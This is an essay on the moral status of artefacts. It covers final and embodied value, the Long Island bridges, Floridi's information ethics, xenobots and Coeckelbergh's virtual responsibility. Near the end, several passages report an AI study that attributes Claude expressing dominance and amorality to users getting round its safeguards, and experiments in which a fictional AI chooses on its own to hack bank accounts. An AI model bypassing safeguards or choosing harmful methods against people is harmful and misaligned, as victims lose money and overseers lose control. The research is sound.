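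Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) make a similar point in *A Distinction in Value* about a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. They accept that people may have come to value the dress because they wished to feel connected to her, but deny that people therefore value it as a means to that connection. Similarly, someone can value a wilderness because no human has touched it, even if nobody will ever be able to visit.

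They also distinguish two ways a thing could be valuable because people value it. People's attitudes could be the reason it is valuable, or a background condition that must hold for something else to be the reason. A chess move is legal because of where the pieces stand, but only given the conventions of chess. Likewise, the dress may be valuable because it belonged to Diana, but only given that people admire her. An admirer who wants to protect the dress will give Diana's ownership as the reason, not their own feelings. So even if all value ultimately depends on human attitudes, those attitudes can be a background condition, as the conventions of chess are.

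Tucker argues in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* that these examples contradict the accounts of final value that their defenders give. The pen is valuable because it was useful, and it was useful because freeing slaves was good. Its value therefore comes from the value of something else, while a thing with final value should be worth caring about independently. The dress has the same problem, since it would not have its value if Diana had been a villain. Tucker thinks such things have sentimental value instead.

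The argument assumes that if we care about one thing because another matters, we cannot also care about the first for its own sake. That seems doubtful. A man has a special reason to care about his granddaughter because she is his daughter's child, yet he cares about the girl for her own sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen could likewise say that we care about the dress for its own sake, even though they openly trace its value to the importance of something else. In any case, sentimental value would also be a reason to protect the dress from moths.

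### Duties regarding a thing

If a museum leaves the dress in a damp cellar until it rots, the staff have done something wrong, but they have not wronged the dress. Kant distinguished duties *to* a being from duties *regarding* it, and the museum's duty to look after the dress is of the second kind. As with the neighbour's car, the museum owes this duty to people, such as the donor, the visitors or perhaps people not yet born.

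Final value doesn't make the dress a moral patient. Preserving it "for its own sake" only means that we are not preserving it as a means to something else. Acting for a friend's sake means serving her interests, so the phrase can misleadingly suggest that the dress has interests too.

Valuing an artefact doesn't make it an agent. Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, and the value of the pen he used comes from what he did. A pen that a tyrant used to sign death warrants might also be worth keeping, as a reminder, but neither pen deserves praise or blame for how it was used.

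Philosophers also disagree about whether the existence of a valued object makes the world better. Kagan says the world is richer because the pen exists. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen doubt that we think the world is a better place because Diana's dress exists, even if we think nobody should destroy it. Their view seems right about the dress. It would be odd to regret that Diana didn't own twice as many dresses, but it would still be wrong to burn the ones she had. The value people give to things mostly affects how we should treat what already exists, and gives us little reason to make more of it.

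### How a sea dyke can embody safety

Designers, by contrast, decide what will exist. In value-sensitive design, they are meant to take moral values into account systematically, on the assumption that a finished product can somehow contain those values. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, two philosophers at Delft, defend this assumption in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, the 2014 volume that Kroes edited with Verbeek.

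They first set aside intrinsic final value, which a technical artefact is unlikely to have because it is a physical object *with a function*, and functions depend on what people intend. They also set aside instrumental value, which in their view is not really value at all. A knife may be good for cutting, but that gives me no reason to use it unless I have some reason to cut. So they look for final values that an artefact has through its relation to its designers.

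Under their definition, an artefact embodies a final value *G* if its designed features can achieve or contribute to *G* in appropriate circumstances, and if they can do so because somebody designed the artefact for *G*. They offer this as a sufficient condition and leave open whether it is also necessary.

A sea dyke meets the condition. Its function is to protect the land behind it from flooding, and van de Poel and Kroes think we can hardly separate this from keeping the inhabitants safe. Safety also governs the legal norms and design methods for dykes. An ordinary knife does not meet the condition. Cutting bread with it may contribute to somebody's health, but health is not part of the knife's function or its designers' aim.

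Van de Poel and Kroes distinguish the *intended* value, which designers hope to put into the artefact, from the *embodied* value, which they succeed in putting there, and from the *realised* value, which people obtain in practice. The three can come apart:

| Case | Intended | Embodied | Realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound dyke holds in a storm | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| A dyke gives way because the engineers misjudged the ground | Safety | None | None |
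| A sound dyke has a gate, which somebody leaves open in a storm | Safety | Safety | None |
| A family uses an ordinary knife to prepare better meals | No final value, only good cutting | None | Health |

The second row explains why good intentions are not enough. The third explains why a flood doesn't prove that the dyke was badly designed.

The dyke and the knife differ less sharply than they seem to, though. A manufacturer might round off a knife's tip so that children don't stab themselves, and then the knife embodies safety. A farmer might build exactly the same dyke around an empty field to grow potatoes there. Two physically identical dykes can therefore embody different values, depending on why people built them. We have already accepted something similar about two identical dresses, only one of which Diana wore.

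Use can change which value an artefact realises. A speed bump outside a school embodies road safety, and drivers respond to it properly by slowing down. On a racetrack, the same bump might test drivers' skill at speed. Van de Poel and Kroes suggest identifying the embodied value as the one people realise when they use the artefact properly. This makes the embodied value easier to check, but they admit that designers could cheat by defining proper use unrealistically. For example, an engineer could call a password system secure on the condition that everybody memorises a new 30-character password each week.

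### Pitt's search for values in a blueprint

Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, defends the opposite view in the same volume. His value neutrality thesis holds that technological artefacts do not have or contain values. Peterson and Spahn similarly claim that artefacts are neutral tools, but they mainly want to deny that artefacts are agents, whereas Pitt asks where the value is supposed to be.

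Pitt defines a value as a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. Artefacts have no motives, so on this definition they have no values. He realises that this could look like settling the question by definition, and he adds two further arguments.

Pitt's first argument is that we can't find the values. If somebody points to the height written on a drawing of a road bridge and calls it the designer's value, Pitt asks how it differs from the number for the depth of the roadbed. In the finished bridge he sees stones and pavement, and he asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh.

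If this argument worked, it would also show that bridges have no functions or owners. They have both, even though we can't see a bridge's function in its stones or find out who owns it by weighing it. We discover such facts by asking about the bridge's history and what people do with it, and embodied value is a fact of the same sort.

Pitt also argues that there are too many values to choose from. Managers decide to bid for a contract, a design team argues over proposals, and others decide on production and marketing. Every decision involves values, so he thinks we learn nothing from being told that the product embodies some. He is right that we should not expect a complex product to embody one person's outlook. But some aims are easier to trace in a design than others. If a law requires a dyke to withstand a certain flood, and the engineers raise their design by a metre to comply, we can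 connect that metre to safety even if the contractor mainly wants to make money.

Pitt disagrees with van de Poel and Kroes partly because they use the word "value" differently. Pitt means what people care about, while van de Poel and Kroes mean what makes something good or bad. They never claim that a dyke cares whether anyone drowns. The remaining question is whether it is useful to call the artefact itself good or bad, as well as its makers. Van de Poel and Kroes think it is. If a pacemaker designed to save lives is likely to kill the patient, we may admire its designers, but we have no reason to admire the pacemaker.

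Pitt also suspects that people who deny neutrality want to blame machines for their own actions. If a driver hits a child because his brakes fail, Pitt says, the fault lies with the driver who neglected them or with whoever made or inspected them. This is a fair warning, but anyone who says that a product embodies a bad value is still blaming people, namely its designers, because the definition of embodied value requires that they designed the product to serve that value.

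### The low bridges of Long Island

The most famous example of a value built into an artefact is the bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. The American political theorist Langdon Winner argued that the urban planner Robert Moses deliberately made them low. In *Morality in Design*'s retelling, cars fit under the bridges but buses did not, so Black residents who could not afford a car were unable to reach the beach.

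If Winner is right, the bridges embody racism. Keeping people away is not a bridge's function, but van de Poel and Kroes also allow for intended side effects. The bridges meet their definition only if they could keep bus passengers from the beach, Moses wanted this, and he made the bridges low for that reason.

In 1999 the sociologist Bernward Joerges challenged the story by pointing out that the rules already kept buses off such parkways, which weakens all three findings. If buses could not legally use the road, higher bridges would not have let them through. Low bridges were also an obvious way to save money on a road for cars. Others have doubted that bus passengers had no way of reaching the beaches.

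Moses may still have been racist. He might have welcomed the ban on buses for racist reasons, or built low bridges in case a later government lifted the ban. But his prejudice alone would not show that the bridges embody it, just as an engineer's concern for safety does not make a weak dyke safe.

Historians could look for letters by Moses or minutes of a planning meeting that mentioned keeping bus passengers away, which would support the claim about his aims. A comparison with other parkways would help to show whether those aims affected the bridges. Suppose, with invented figures, that bridges on similar parkways elsewhere had an average clearance of 2.7 metres. If Moses's bridges had the same clearance, we would not need racism to explain it, but if they were 40 centimetres lower and no cheaper, the suspicion of racism would be much stronger. Historians would also need old timetables and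 maps to find out who could get to the beach.

Van de Poel and Kroes know that the history is in dispute and accept Winner's version only for the sake of argument. That is reasonable, because somebody could build such bridges. But the case also reveals a weakness in their definition. Pitt imagines that manufacturers respond to the bridges by making lower buses. The bridges would then no longer keep anyone out, although nobody had altered them. The definition doesn't tell us whether they would have lost their bad value or kept it in circumstances that were no longer "appropriate".

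If Moses only wanted to save money but his bridges still excluded poor people, Brey would call that exclusion an accidental negative factor. The harm could be just as great as if he had intended it, and the city would have just as much reason to rebuild the bridges.

### What value cannot tell us about responsibility

Coeckelbergh's main objection to Magnani is that valuing is something people do to an object, whereas calling the object a moral agent is a claim about what the object does. He adds that he cannot see how people valuing an object could be a reason to hold it responsible. Both points are correct. If thieves use a stolen Rembrandt to pay for weapons, its value explains why they stole it but gives nobody a reason to blame the painting.

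However, this does not work as a criticism of Magnani, because he also says that artefacts are not responsible. Embodied value doesn't make artefacts responsible either. A pacemaker can be good, and a gas chamber abhorrent, without being responsible for anything.

Coeckelbergh also thinks this approach has the same problem as the standard account, because we would need access to people's minds to know what value they really assign to a thing. This objection is less convincing, because people show what they value by what they insure, repair, hand down and refuse to sell. Designers' aims are harder to establish, as the Long Island bridges show, but courts and historians often work out what people intended from documents and conduct.

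Whether or not an artefact is an agent, its value helps us decide how we ought to treat it, for instance whether we may throw it away. It also gives us a way to criticise a design before anyone has been hurt.

### Values in AI systems

Developers of language models now write down the values they intend. In January 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic published a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character and values it wants its model Claude to have. Historians have no comparable document about Moses's bridges, but the constitution is evidence only of the values Anthropic intended.

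In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model to identify the values that Claude expressed in about 300,000 real conversations, and found more than 3,000. Most were close to what the company wanted, such as helpfulness and transparency. A few, such as dominance and amorality, were not, and the team thought these probably appeared because users had got round the model's safeguards. Van de Poel and Kroes would presumably not count getting round safeguards as proper use, so these conversations would not show that the model embodies dominance.

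However, an artefact can express a value without realising it. A chatbot can sound honest and still recommend the wrong dose to a patient. Researchers would have to find out what happened to the patient to judge whether the chatbot realises safety.

The "because" in the definition is the hardest part to establish. Suppose a developer trains a model to warn people about dangerous combinations of medicines, and it then gives the warning in 90 out of 100 test conversations. If the model gave it in 88 before this training, it probably learned to do so from medical texts, and the developer's effort to make it safer explains very little. If it gave the warning in only 35, the case for saying that the model embodies safety is much stronger. Developers could run this comparison because, unlike bridge builders, they can keep a copy of the system from before the change.

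Harmful patterns that a model learns by accident fit the definition badly. Amazon's recruitment program marked down women's résumés, but nobody designed it to do so, so van de Poel and Kroes's definition gives no reason to say that it embodied sexism. Their car example suggests that this might hold even when the harm is known. Cars pollute because of how engineers designed them, but the engineers don't intend the pollution in the ordinary sense. A company that discovered such a bias and kept using the program could therefore claim that the program embodied no unfair value, although it would still have to explain to the women why it had kept rejecting them.

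## Value that artefacts are said to have in themselves: information ethics

Luciano Floridi, in *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, claims that everything that exists deserves some respect simply for being what it is. On his view, artefacts also have a kind of worth that doesn't depend on anybody's attitudes or aims. By contrast, Princess Diana's dress is worth more than other dresses only because people admired her, and a dyke embodies safety only because engineers designed it to protect people. The worth that Floridi describes may be tiny, and other considerations can override it, but it makes every artefact, stone and star a moral patient.

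Floridi calls the theory *information ethics* because it describes each thing as an *information object*. Such an object consists of data about the thing's state and features, together with the operations by which it reacts to other things. *There's something about Mary* (Himma, 2004) quotes Floridi's example of a pawn in chess. A player who has lost the wooden piece can use a bottle top instead, because only the pawn's colour, its position and the rules for how it moves matter in the game. Floridi describes people and paintings in the same way, and uses the term *infosphere* for the environment that all these objects form.

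### From persons to everything that exists

Floridi presents his claim as the latest step in a long process. Moral concern has spread from citizens to all human beings, then to animals and then, for some environmental philosophers, to every living thing or to the land as a whole. Floridi, in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, asks what is the most general set of attributes that gives something intrinsic value. Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, reconstructs the argument of that paper roughly as follows:

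1. People who think that only humans have intrinsic value usually point to rationality or free will. But they also value humans who lack these because of illness or injury.
2. The value of such humans must therefore rest on something they share with animals, such as the capacity to suffer.
3. Stopping at living things would leave out objects that many people already respect, such as large rocks in a wild landscape and works of cultural heritage.
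4. The minimal condition that all these things share is that they are information objects.
5. So every information object has at least some intrinsic value.

Floridi adds that anyone who excludes lifeless things has chosen a level of abstraction that distinguishes the living from the lifeless, and he considers this choice arbitrary.

Brey accepts that some lifeless things deserve respect but rejects the last step, for two reasons. First, people can respect a thing without thinking it has intrinsic value, as when they respect a flag for what it stands for or a neighbour's belongings for the neighbour's sake. Second, even if rocks, animals and paintings all had intrinsic value, each might have it for a different reason rather than because of a property they share. They all have a location, for example, but nobody thinks this makes them valuable.

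The charge of arbitrariness is also weaker than it looks, because things can go well or badly for a dog but not, it seems, for a stone. Choosing a level of abstraction that leaves out this difference needs at least as much justification as choosing one that includes it.

### Entropy and the four laws

Ethical theories centred on living things usually treat suffering as the basic evil. Floridi replaces it with *entropy*, by which he means the destruction or corruption of information objects. Destruction ends an object's existence, while corruption removes some of its properties and leaves a different, poorer object. He insists that this is not the entropy of physics. Four laws follow, which he numbers from zero:

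- 0\. Nobody ought to cause entropy in the infosphere.
- 1\. Moral agents ought to prevent entropy.
- 2\. They ought to remove it.
- 3\. They ought to promote the flourishing of information objects and of the whole infosphere, by preserving, cultivating and enriching them.

The lower the number of the law that an action breaks, the worse the action is. An action deserves praise if it causes no entropy and satisfies at least one of the other laws. Floridi accepts that most actions we call good fall short of this, because they cause some entropy even though they leave the infosphere in a better state overall.

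Floridi and Sanders proposed a more formal version for computers in 2001. It ranks the possible states of all data and software from better to worse. An action is evil if it can lead from at least one state to a worse one, and good otherwise. This is very strict, since a backup program that saves files in a million situations but overwrites a file in one rare situation would be evil.

Floridi and Sanders say that this ordering expresses human value judgements. Their example is a program that deletes data, which is bad if the data are useful but helpful tidying if no program can reach them any more. So even if an object has minimal worth without anyone valuing it, people still have to judge whether a change makes things better or worse. Likewise, a sculptor who carves a statue destroys a block of marble, and we call this enrichment because we prefer the statue.

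### Artificial evil

Floridi and Sanders call the evil that artificial agents produce *artificial evil* and add it to the traditional categories of moral and natural evil. They define an evil action as one that severely and unnecessarily damages a moral patient's welfare, or could do so. They prefer "damage" to "harm" because "harm" suggests a creature with a nervous system. One of their examples is a computer-based monitor that restarts during an operation, putting the patient at greater risk, because its software isn't fully compatible with other programs.

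They accept that some artificial evil, such as pollution, is really moral evil, because it depends directly on what people do. They think autonomous software is different, and compare its makers to parents, who may share some blame for what their child does but don't normally take on the child's guilt. Siponen (2005), in *A Pragmatic Evaluation of the Theory of Information Ethics*, replies that programmers control software far more closely than parents control children. He thinks the monitor restarted because a developer didn't test it enough.

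Siponen seems right about the monitor, which needn't have learnt anything or acted unpredictably. Another remark by Floridi and Sanders supports him. They say that a death from smallpox would now be a moral evil rather than a natural one, because people can prevent it. By the same reasoning, a type of software failure stops being merely an artificial evil once engineers know how to prevent it.

Floridi and Sanders also claim that artificial evil can be done to software as well as by it. When a virus corrupts another program, they regard that program as a patient with moral standing.

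### Being a patient and being an agent

The claim that artefacts have value in themselves is logically separate from the claim that something without a mind can be a moral agent, although Floridi holds both. He says a moral agent must be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and able to cause good or evil. In his view a moral patient only has to exist, so a stone is a moral patient but not a moral agent.

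One can also accept either claim without the other. Someone who thinks that we can wrong only beings with feelings might still call a mindless care robot a moral agent, because it can hurt people. Another person might think that every rock deserves respect but that only humans can do right or wrong. Himma points out that describing something as an information object does not show whether it meets the conditions for moral agency.

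In *Ethics for things*, Adam (2008) defends information ethics' treatment of things by drawing on actor-network theory (associated with Latour), Magnani's moral mediators and Dennett's "as if" intentionality. Latour and Magnani mainly describe what things do to and for people, so their ideas seem to fit the claim about agents better than the claim about patients.

The two claims affect each other when someone holds both, because whether a thing can cause good or evil depends on what counts as a moral patient. Suppose an adaptive program only deletes temporary files on a computer that nobody uses. It can do neither good nor evil if only people and animals are moral patients, but it is a moral agent if files are patients too. Information ethics therefore makes the class of moral agents much larger. Siponen notes that when Floridi and Sanders explained moral agency, they used the well-being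 of hospital patients as their example and didn't mention entropy. He suspects they realised that people don't see what entropy has to do with evil.

### Spam, letters and a virus

Deleting an unwanted advertisement from a mailbox destroys something that exists, so it breaks law 0. Floridi says he isn't concerned with an email's value as a message, so presumably the email counts in the same way as a stone does, however dull or interesting the message is. But deleting it also tidies the mailbox and saves the user's time, which is clearly enough to override the email's worth.

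Suppose next that a man clearing his late aunt's flat burns the only copy of her letters. This also breaks law 0, but most people would think the letters a far greater loss than an advertisement. Minimal worth can't explain the difference, because everything has it equally. Floridi would have to say that the infosphere as a whole loses more when the letters burn. An earlier version of his laws, which Siponen quotes, requires agents to increase the quantity, quality and variety of information. Something unique presumably adds more variety than one of a million identical advertisements. *The moral status of information and information technologies* makes irreplaceability more central, as one of two relational properties that could be a basis for moral status.

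Floridi once suggested that the theory could, if necessary, borrow its calculations from information theory, the mathematical study of communication. This would have the strange result that burning pages of random typing is much worse than burning the aunt's letters, even if both are the same length. In random typing, where each of the 26 letters and the space is equally likely, every character carries log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits of information. English is much more predictable, and Claude Shannon, who founded the field, estimated that it carries only about one bit per character. The aunt's letters, at 100,000 characters, would therefore contain about 100,000 bits, and the random typing about 475,000.

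Siponen applies Floridi's theory to a computer virus. The theory gives every information object a right to persist and to develop in a way appropriate to its nature, and a virus's nature is to spread. Siponen concludes that erasing a virus is wrong in itself, though less wrong than letting it run. Floridi could accept this, because erasing the virus causes a little entropy but prevents a lot. He and Sanders hold that only actions are evil in themselves, and that a virus is evil only derivatively, because it regularly causes evil. They say that this doesn't justify abusing it.

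So far, minimal worth hasn't changed any decision, but it might break ties. An engineer who could protect a computer equally well by deleting a virus or by isolating it would have a reason to isolate it. More generally, minimal worth would forbid people to destroy things for no reason. Himma thinks that even the weakest kind of moral standing must rule out at least this, since otherwise it would protect nothing.

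Floridi's example of a boy who throws stones at abandoned cars looks like a case of this kind. According to Siponen, Floridi argues that existing theories, especially Kant's, have trouble with harmless vandalism. Siponen answers that a Kantian could object to it because it may make the boy vicious. He also asks whether a martial artist who breaks bricks for fun does anything wrong. If fun is a good enough reason to break a brick, it seems a good enough reason to dent an abandoned car, and then the car's minimal worth doesn't make the boy's act wrong either.

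Minimal worth might also add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that an email is worth a millionth as much as a minute of somebody's life. A company that deletes ten billion spam messages a year would then destroy 10,000 minutes' worth of value, or about a week. The time its users save would easily justify this. But if each email were worth a hundredth of a minute, the loss would be about 190 years of life, and the company would have to calculate carefully whether the time saved justified it. Floridi gives no weights, so we can't tell from his theory which of these results to expect.

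### Mary and a vat of toxic waste

Himma asks what exactly is supposed to have the worth. In his example, Mary is a living body made of molecules, while the information object that corresponds to her is a set of propositions and functions that describe her. That set is abstract, like a number, so respecting Mary might be quite different from respecting the set. Similarly, burning the letters destroys the paper but leaves every true proposition about them true. If information objects are abstract, it's hard to see how anyone could damage one.

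Floridi can answer that he means Mary herself, described at an informational level. This avoids the problem, but then the worth belongs to Mary, and calling her an information object doesn't explain why she has it. Himma concludes that Floridi's arguments are inadequate and that the theory conflicts with ordinary moral intuitions.

Brey thinks the theory can't account for differences in value, because it gives a human being the same worth as a vat of toxic waste, and a play by Shakespeare the same worth as pulp fiction. Floridi denies treating people as no more important than stones or files. He says that the informational description provides only a minimum, and that we can use other levels of abstraction to deal with more human values. Brey expects a reply of this kind and answers that these further values lie outside information ethics. That seems right, because the considerations that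 settled all three cases above also came from outside it.

Brey also argues that intrinsic value can't depend on an observer, while information usually does. The rings of a tree show its age only to someone who has concepts such as "tree" and "year". Floridi answers that reality ultimately consists of differences that exist independently of any mind. Brey grants that this could be true but finds no compelling argument for it, and asks why such differences would give anything value.

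Siponen mainly objects that the theory is too demanding, since it seems to make it wrong to fish, fell trees or even kill cockroaches that spread disease. Floridi replies that environmental ethics accepts culling, and that his injunction is to "respect and take care of all entities for their own sake, if you can". He adds that, because people are fallible, it may be better to include too much than too little. Allowing exceptions makes the theory less demanding, but the more easily other considerations override an entity's minimal worth, the less that worth affects what people ought to do.

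Brey would keep much of the theory but base respect on the value that things have, or could have, for persons. Many lifeless things would then deserve respect, though not all. This gives better results in the three cases. The nephew should hesitate because relatives or historians might want the letters, and nobody has a comparable interest in the advertisement or the virus.

### The xenobot

Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj, in *Consider the Xenobot*, argue for the moral standing of some artefacts in a different way, by looking for an artefact that meets environmental philosophers' own criteria. These philosophers mostly exclude artefacts because artefacts are not alive or natural and have no interests of their own. Their example is the xenobot, a tiny machine that researchers build from the stem cells of frog embryos, following a design that a computer has improved over many rounds. Xenobots can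 move through water and heal after damage, and one version can copy itself.

A xenobot is an individual, is arguably alive, and pursues biological goals. But Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj also mention a requirement that the thing arose without human intervention, which a xenobot does not meet. They argue that nature and technology are now too entangled for this to matter. An environmental philosopher could disagree, but would have to explain why origin is so important when people don't think a child conceived in a laboratory counts for less.

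In the end, they rely mainly on the criterion of "being in existence", which the environmental ethicist Hunt proposed in 1980 and which is very close to Floridi's. They also distinguish whether a thing counts morally from what we should consider about it. A xenobot counts because it exists, and we should then also consider its abilities to move, heal and copy itself. They conclude that it is wrong to stop a xenobot from using these abilities without a good reason.

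The example is persuasive mostly because a xenobot resembles an animal, so it gives little support to the claim that an email has some minimal worth. Hoły-Łuczaj has argued that digital artefacts have no moral standing, because they have no physical integrity to damage. On that view, the aunt's paper letters would have moral standing, but the spam and the virus would not. Yet if she had written emails and only one copy of them survived, deleting it would destroy as much of what her family cares about. So neither existence nor physical form seems to explain why her letters matter.

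## Moral agency by appearance, and how people blame machines

The xenobot's resemblance to an animal made much of the case for its moral standing. Coeckelbergh thinks resemblance can matter for moral agency too. He proposes that we may treat a machine as a moral agent to the extent that it appears to be one, whether or not it has a mind. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. We cannot look into anyone else's mind, and in ordinary life we don't try to.
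2. We treat other people as free and responsible because of how they appear to us when we deal with them.
3. This practice is good enough to sustain moral life among humans.
4. We can't look into a machine's mind either, so we should judge machines in the same way.
5. So if a machine appears to be a moral agent, we may ascribe agency and responsibility to it, in proportion to how far it appears so.

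Coeckelbergh calls agency and responsibility ascribed in this way *virtual*. He thinks even criminal courts ascribe responsibility this way. A court cannot check whether the defendant had free will at the moment of the crime, so it reconstructs the scene and imagines what the people involved were thinking. Some reconstructions are better than others, so virtual responsibility does not depend only on an onlooker's feelings.

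In Coeckelbergh's account, a robot has virtual agency if it appears to act on a mental state. To have virtual *moral* agency, it must also appear to act freely, apply moral standards and use moral imagination, for instance by putting itself in someone else's place. In 2009 he expected some robots to have virtual agency soon, but he said that none yet appeared to be a moral agent, and he doubted that anyone would build one that did in the near future. Until someone did, he wanted people to blame designers and users, who would have to show that they were not responsible.

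Language models have probably made that estimate out of date. A chatbot can now write an apology, explain what it should have done and describe how the other person may have felt. On Coeckelbergh's account, whether it also responds to moral reasons doesn't matter if the appearance is good enough. But the appearance has to last, and a chatbot that defends a decision and then drops it as soon as the user objects may not appear to be a free agent for long.

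### Blame as theatre

Coeckelbergh thinks that if a machine's responsibility is virtual, our blame should be virtual too. He disagrees with Himma, holding that punishment requires only the appearance of an unpleasant mental state. Designers could build a robot that looks unhappy when its owner scolds it, and a few words might be enough punishment. Virtual punishment could satisfy a wish for revenge without hurting anyone, but he suspects that it would make society less humane.

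Coeckelbergh compares social life to theatre. We judge an actor by whether he convincingly appears to have his character's desires and emotions, not by whether he has them. Coeckelbergh thinks we mostly treat one another this way too. In his comparison, machines are new actors whose scripts and masks are chosen by people. The comparison works best for computer-controlled characters in virtual worlds. Players happily hold such a character responsible for what it does, though nobody seriously thinks it has a mind.

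However, theatre audiences can enjoy the appearance of murder because they can distinguish it from real murder. When Othello smothers Desdemona, nobody calls the police, even if the actor's rage is more convincing than a real murderer's. If the actress stopped breathing, everyone would want to know what had really happened and whether the actor had meant it.

### Whether appearances are more than evidence

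Coeckelbergh is right that we rely on appearances when we judge other people, but we usually treat them as evidence of something else. Suppose a colleague walks past without returning your greeting on Monday, and you think him rude. On Tuesday you learn that he is deaf in one ear. You conclude that he was never rude, not that he was rude on Monday and has since improved. That conclusion makes sense only if rudeness depends on more than how he appeared to you at the time.

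Coeckelbergh could answer that the news about his hearing is just another appearance, and that we never get behind appearances. But then "appearance" covers all the evidence we could ever have, including evidence about how a robot works. Someone who knows that a robot plays a recorded apology whenever it bumps into something could judge it better than someone who only hears the apology. This broad meaning of "appearance" makes the account more sensible, but also brings it close to the standard account, whose defenders already judge by the available evidence whether something has the capacities of a moral agent.

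The two would still differ when the evidence is inconclusive. We may never find out whether some future machine has a mind, but we would have to decide how to treat it. Judging by appearances is less reasonable with a machine built to imitate us than with another human. Distress often causes a child to cry, so the child's tears are evidence of distress, but a doll's tears show only that it has a water tank inside.

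### What a maker could buy

Suppose two delivery robots differ only in their front panels, and each drives over a pedestrian's foot. One flashes an error code, while the other lowers its eyes and says in an unsteady voice that it should have looked. The second robot appears more like a moral agent, so there is a better case for assigning it virtual responsibility. If that reduces the manufacturer's responsibility, a manufacturer could make itself less responsible for an injury just by adding a screen and a loudspeaker.

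In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr warns that the more we humanise AI systems, the easier it becomes for their creators to dodge responsibility. Coeckelbergh knows that designers choose how a robot appears, and points out that they can meet his condition more easily than the standard one because the robot needn't have a mind. But he presents this mainly as a challenge for designers rather than as a temptation.

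Coeckelbergh could reply that a sad face is not enough, because the robot must also appear free and morally imaginative. Meeting that condition would cost a maker more, but it would still be possible. A better reply is that a robot can have some responsibility without its maker having less. Coeckelbergh leaves open how a military robot and the humans around it should share responsibility for a shooting. But he also says that we should blame designers and users "unless and until" somebody builds a machine that appears to be a moral agent, which suggests that we might then stop. He would do better to drop this limit, since designers are still answerable for what they chose to build.

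The word "virtual" causes a different problem. Coeckelbergh says that if we ascribe virtual responsibility to something, we should not try to blame or punish it for real. To follow this advice, we have to know how real blame differs from virtual blame. The obvious answer is that somebody can deserve real blame or suffer from it, but this depends on the inner states he wanted to leave aside.

Coeckelbergh also says that we ascribe virtual responsibility to one another. His advice would then rule out real punishment for humans, and a court could give a fraudster only a pretend sentence. He might accept some of this, because he urges caution in judging people and finds the usual arguments for punishment weak. But if he makes an exception for humans because they really are responsible, he brings back the distinction between real and apparent agents.

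### The turn to relations

Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, openly rejects that distinction. He says a robot can appear to people in several ways, and none of them, including "mere machine", is automatically the correct one. The paper is mostly about whether machines have moral standing, rather than about blame. Philosophers usually argue that a thing has a certain property, that everything with this property has a certain moral status, and that the thing therefore has that status. Coeckelbergh doubts both premises. He repeats his point about inner states and adds that we have no book of values that tells us which property matters.

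He also thinks this way of reasoning fails to make sense of how people behave. Elderly people who use Paro, a robot that looks like a baby seal, may know that it is a machine and still stroke it and talk to it as they would to a pet. A philosopher who starts from properties can only tell them they are mistaken.

Coeckelbergh starts instead from the relation between the person and the robot. How Paro appears to a woman in a nursing home depends on their history together and on whether the staff encourage her or disapprove. It also depends on her language and culture, which may make it natural to call the robot "it" or "he". Moral standing develops within such relations, so nobody can determine it beforehand by examining the robot. He recommends asking the people who design robots and live with them, because they know things about robots that they may never have put into words.

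This removes the problem with "virtual", because there is no longer a real status for the virtual one to fall short of. Coeckelbergh also accepts Torrance's criticism that the original worry about other minds was itself Cartesian, because it assumed that knowledge requires absolute certainty. Coeckelbergh now says that we already have some knowledge of those we have a relation with. That is often true, but relations can also mislead. Someone who has exchanged loving messages with a swindler for a year has a relation with him but is badly wrong about him.

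Coeckelbergh writes that "some ways of seeing may be better than others", but that we have to compare them in particular situations. Such comparisons are difficult to make without appealing to properties. In a slave-owning society, language, laws and habits all present slaves as things to buy and sell. Coeckelbergh wants to be able to criticise this. The natural criticism is that slaves could suffer and had plans for their own lives, whatever their relations with their owners. But this criticism appeals to the slaves' properties.

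The relational view is also harder to apply to blame than to affection. The woman can treat Paro as a pet while her grandson treats it as a toy, and neither has to change their view. But if a care robot breaks her arm and they disagree about whether the robot did wrong, the idea that there can be several truths about one robot doesn't help them much. Coeckelbergh makes no claim about any robot's status, and he doubts that relations with robots will ever be like those with a person who can appeal to our responsibility.

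### How much people blame an AI system

Coeckelbergh wants to start from what people do, so experiments on blame are relevant to his account. In two older studies, with 746 and 194 participants (PsyPost, 2023), people judged a driver who used an AI assistant. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports that they called the assistant a tool but still held it partly responsible. Paro's owners similarly know it is a machine but treat it as a pet.

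Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which hacked bank accounts led to financial losses, and then rated how much blame each party deserved on a separate scale from 0 to 100. Each version of the story had between about 50 and 90 readers. The average ratings were:

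| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts, and it does | 47 | 87 |
| The human asks the AI to make money, and it chooses to hack accounts | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |
| The AI tells the human to make money by hacking accounts, and the human does | 57 | 87 |
| The AI tells the human to make money, and the human chooses to hack accounts | 26 | 94 |

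People blame AI systems, and they blame an AI much more if it chose the harmful method itself. This fits Coeckelbergh's view that apparent freedom matters. But participants didn't treat the AI quite like a person. A human who chose to hack the accounts was rated 94, while an AI that made the same choice was rated 74. The evidence on this point is mixed. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that blame depended on whether an agent had violated a norm, not on whether it was a human or a machine.

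Carro and Lagnado also tested stories that include the AI's developer. In one version, the user asked for money and left the AI unsupervised, and the developer had skipped the security tests. Participants blamed the user less than when the story didn't mention a developer, but they blamed the AI about as much as before. They rated the developer and the AI about equally as causes of the loss. So the AI's apparent independence did not stop participants from seeing the developer as a cause, at least when the story stated plainly what the developer had failed to do.

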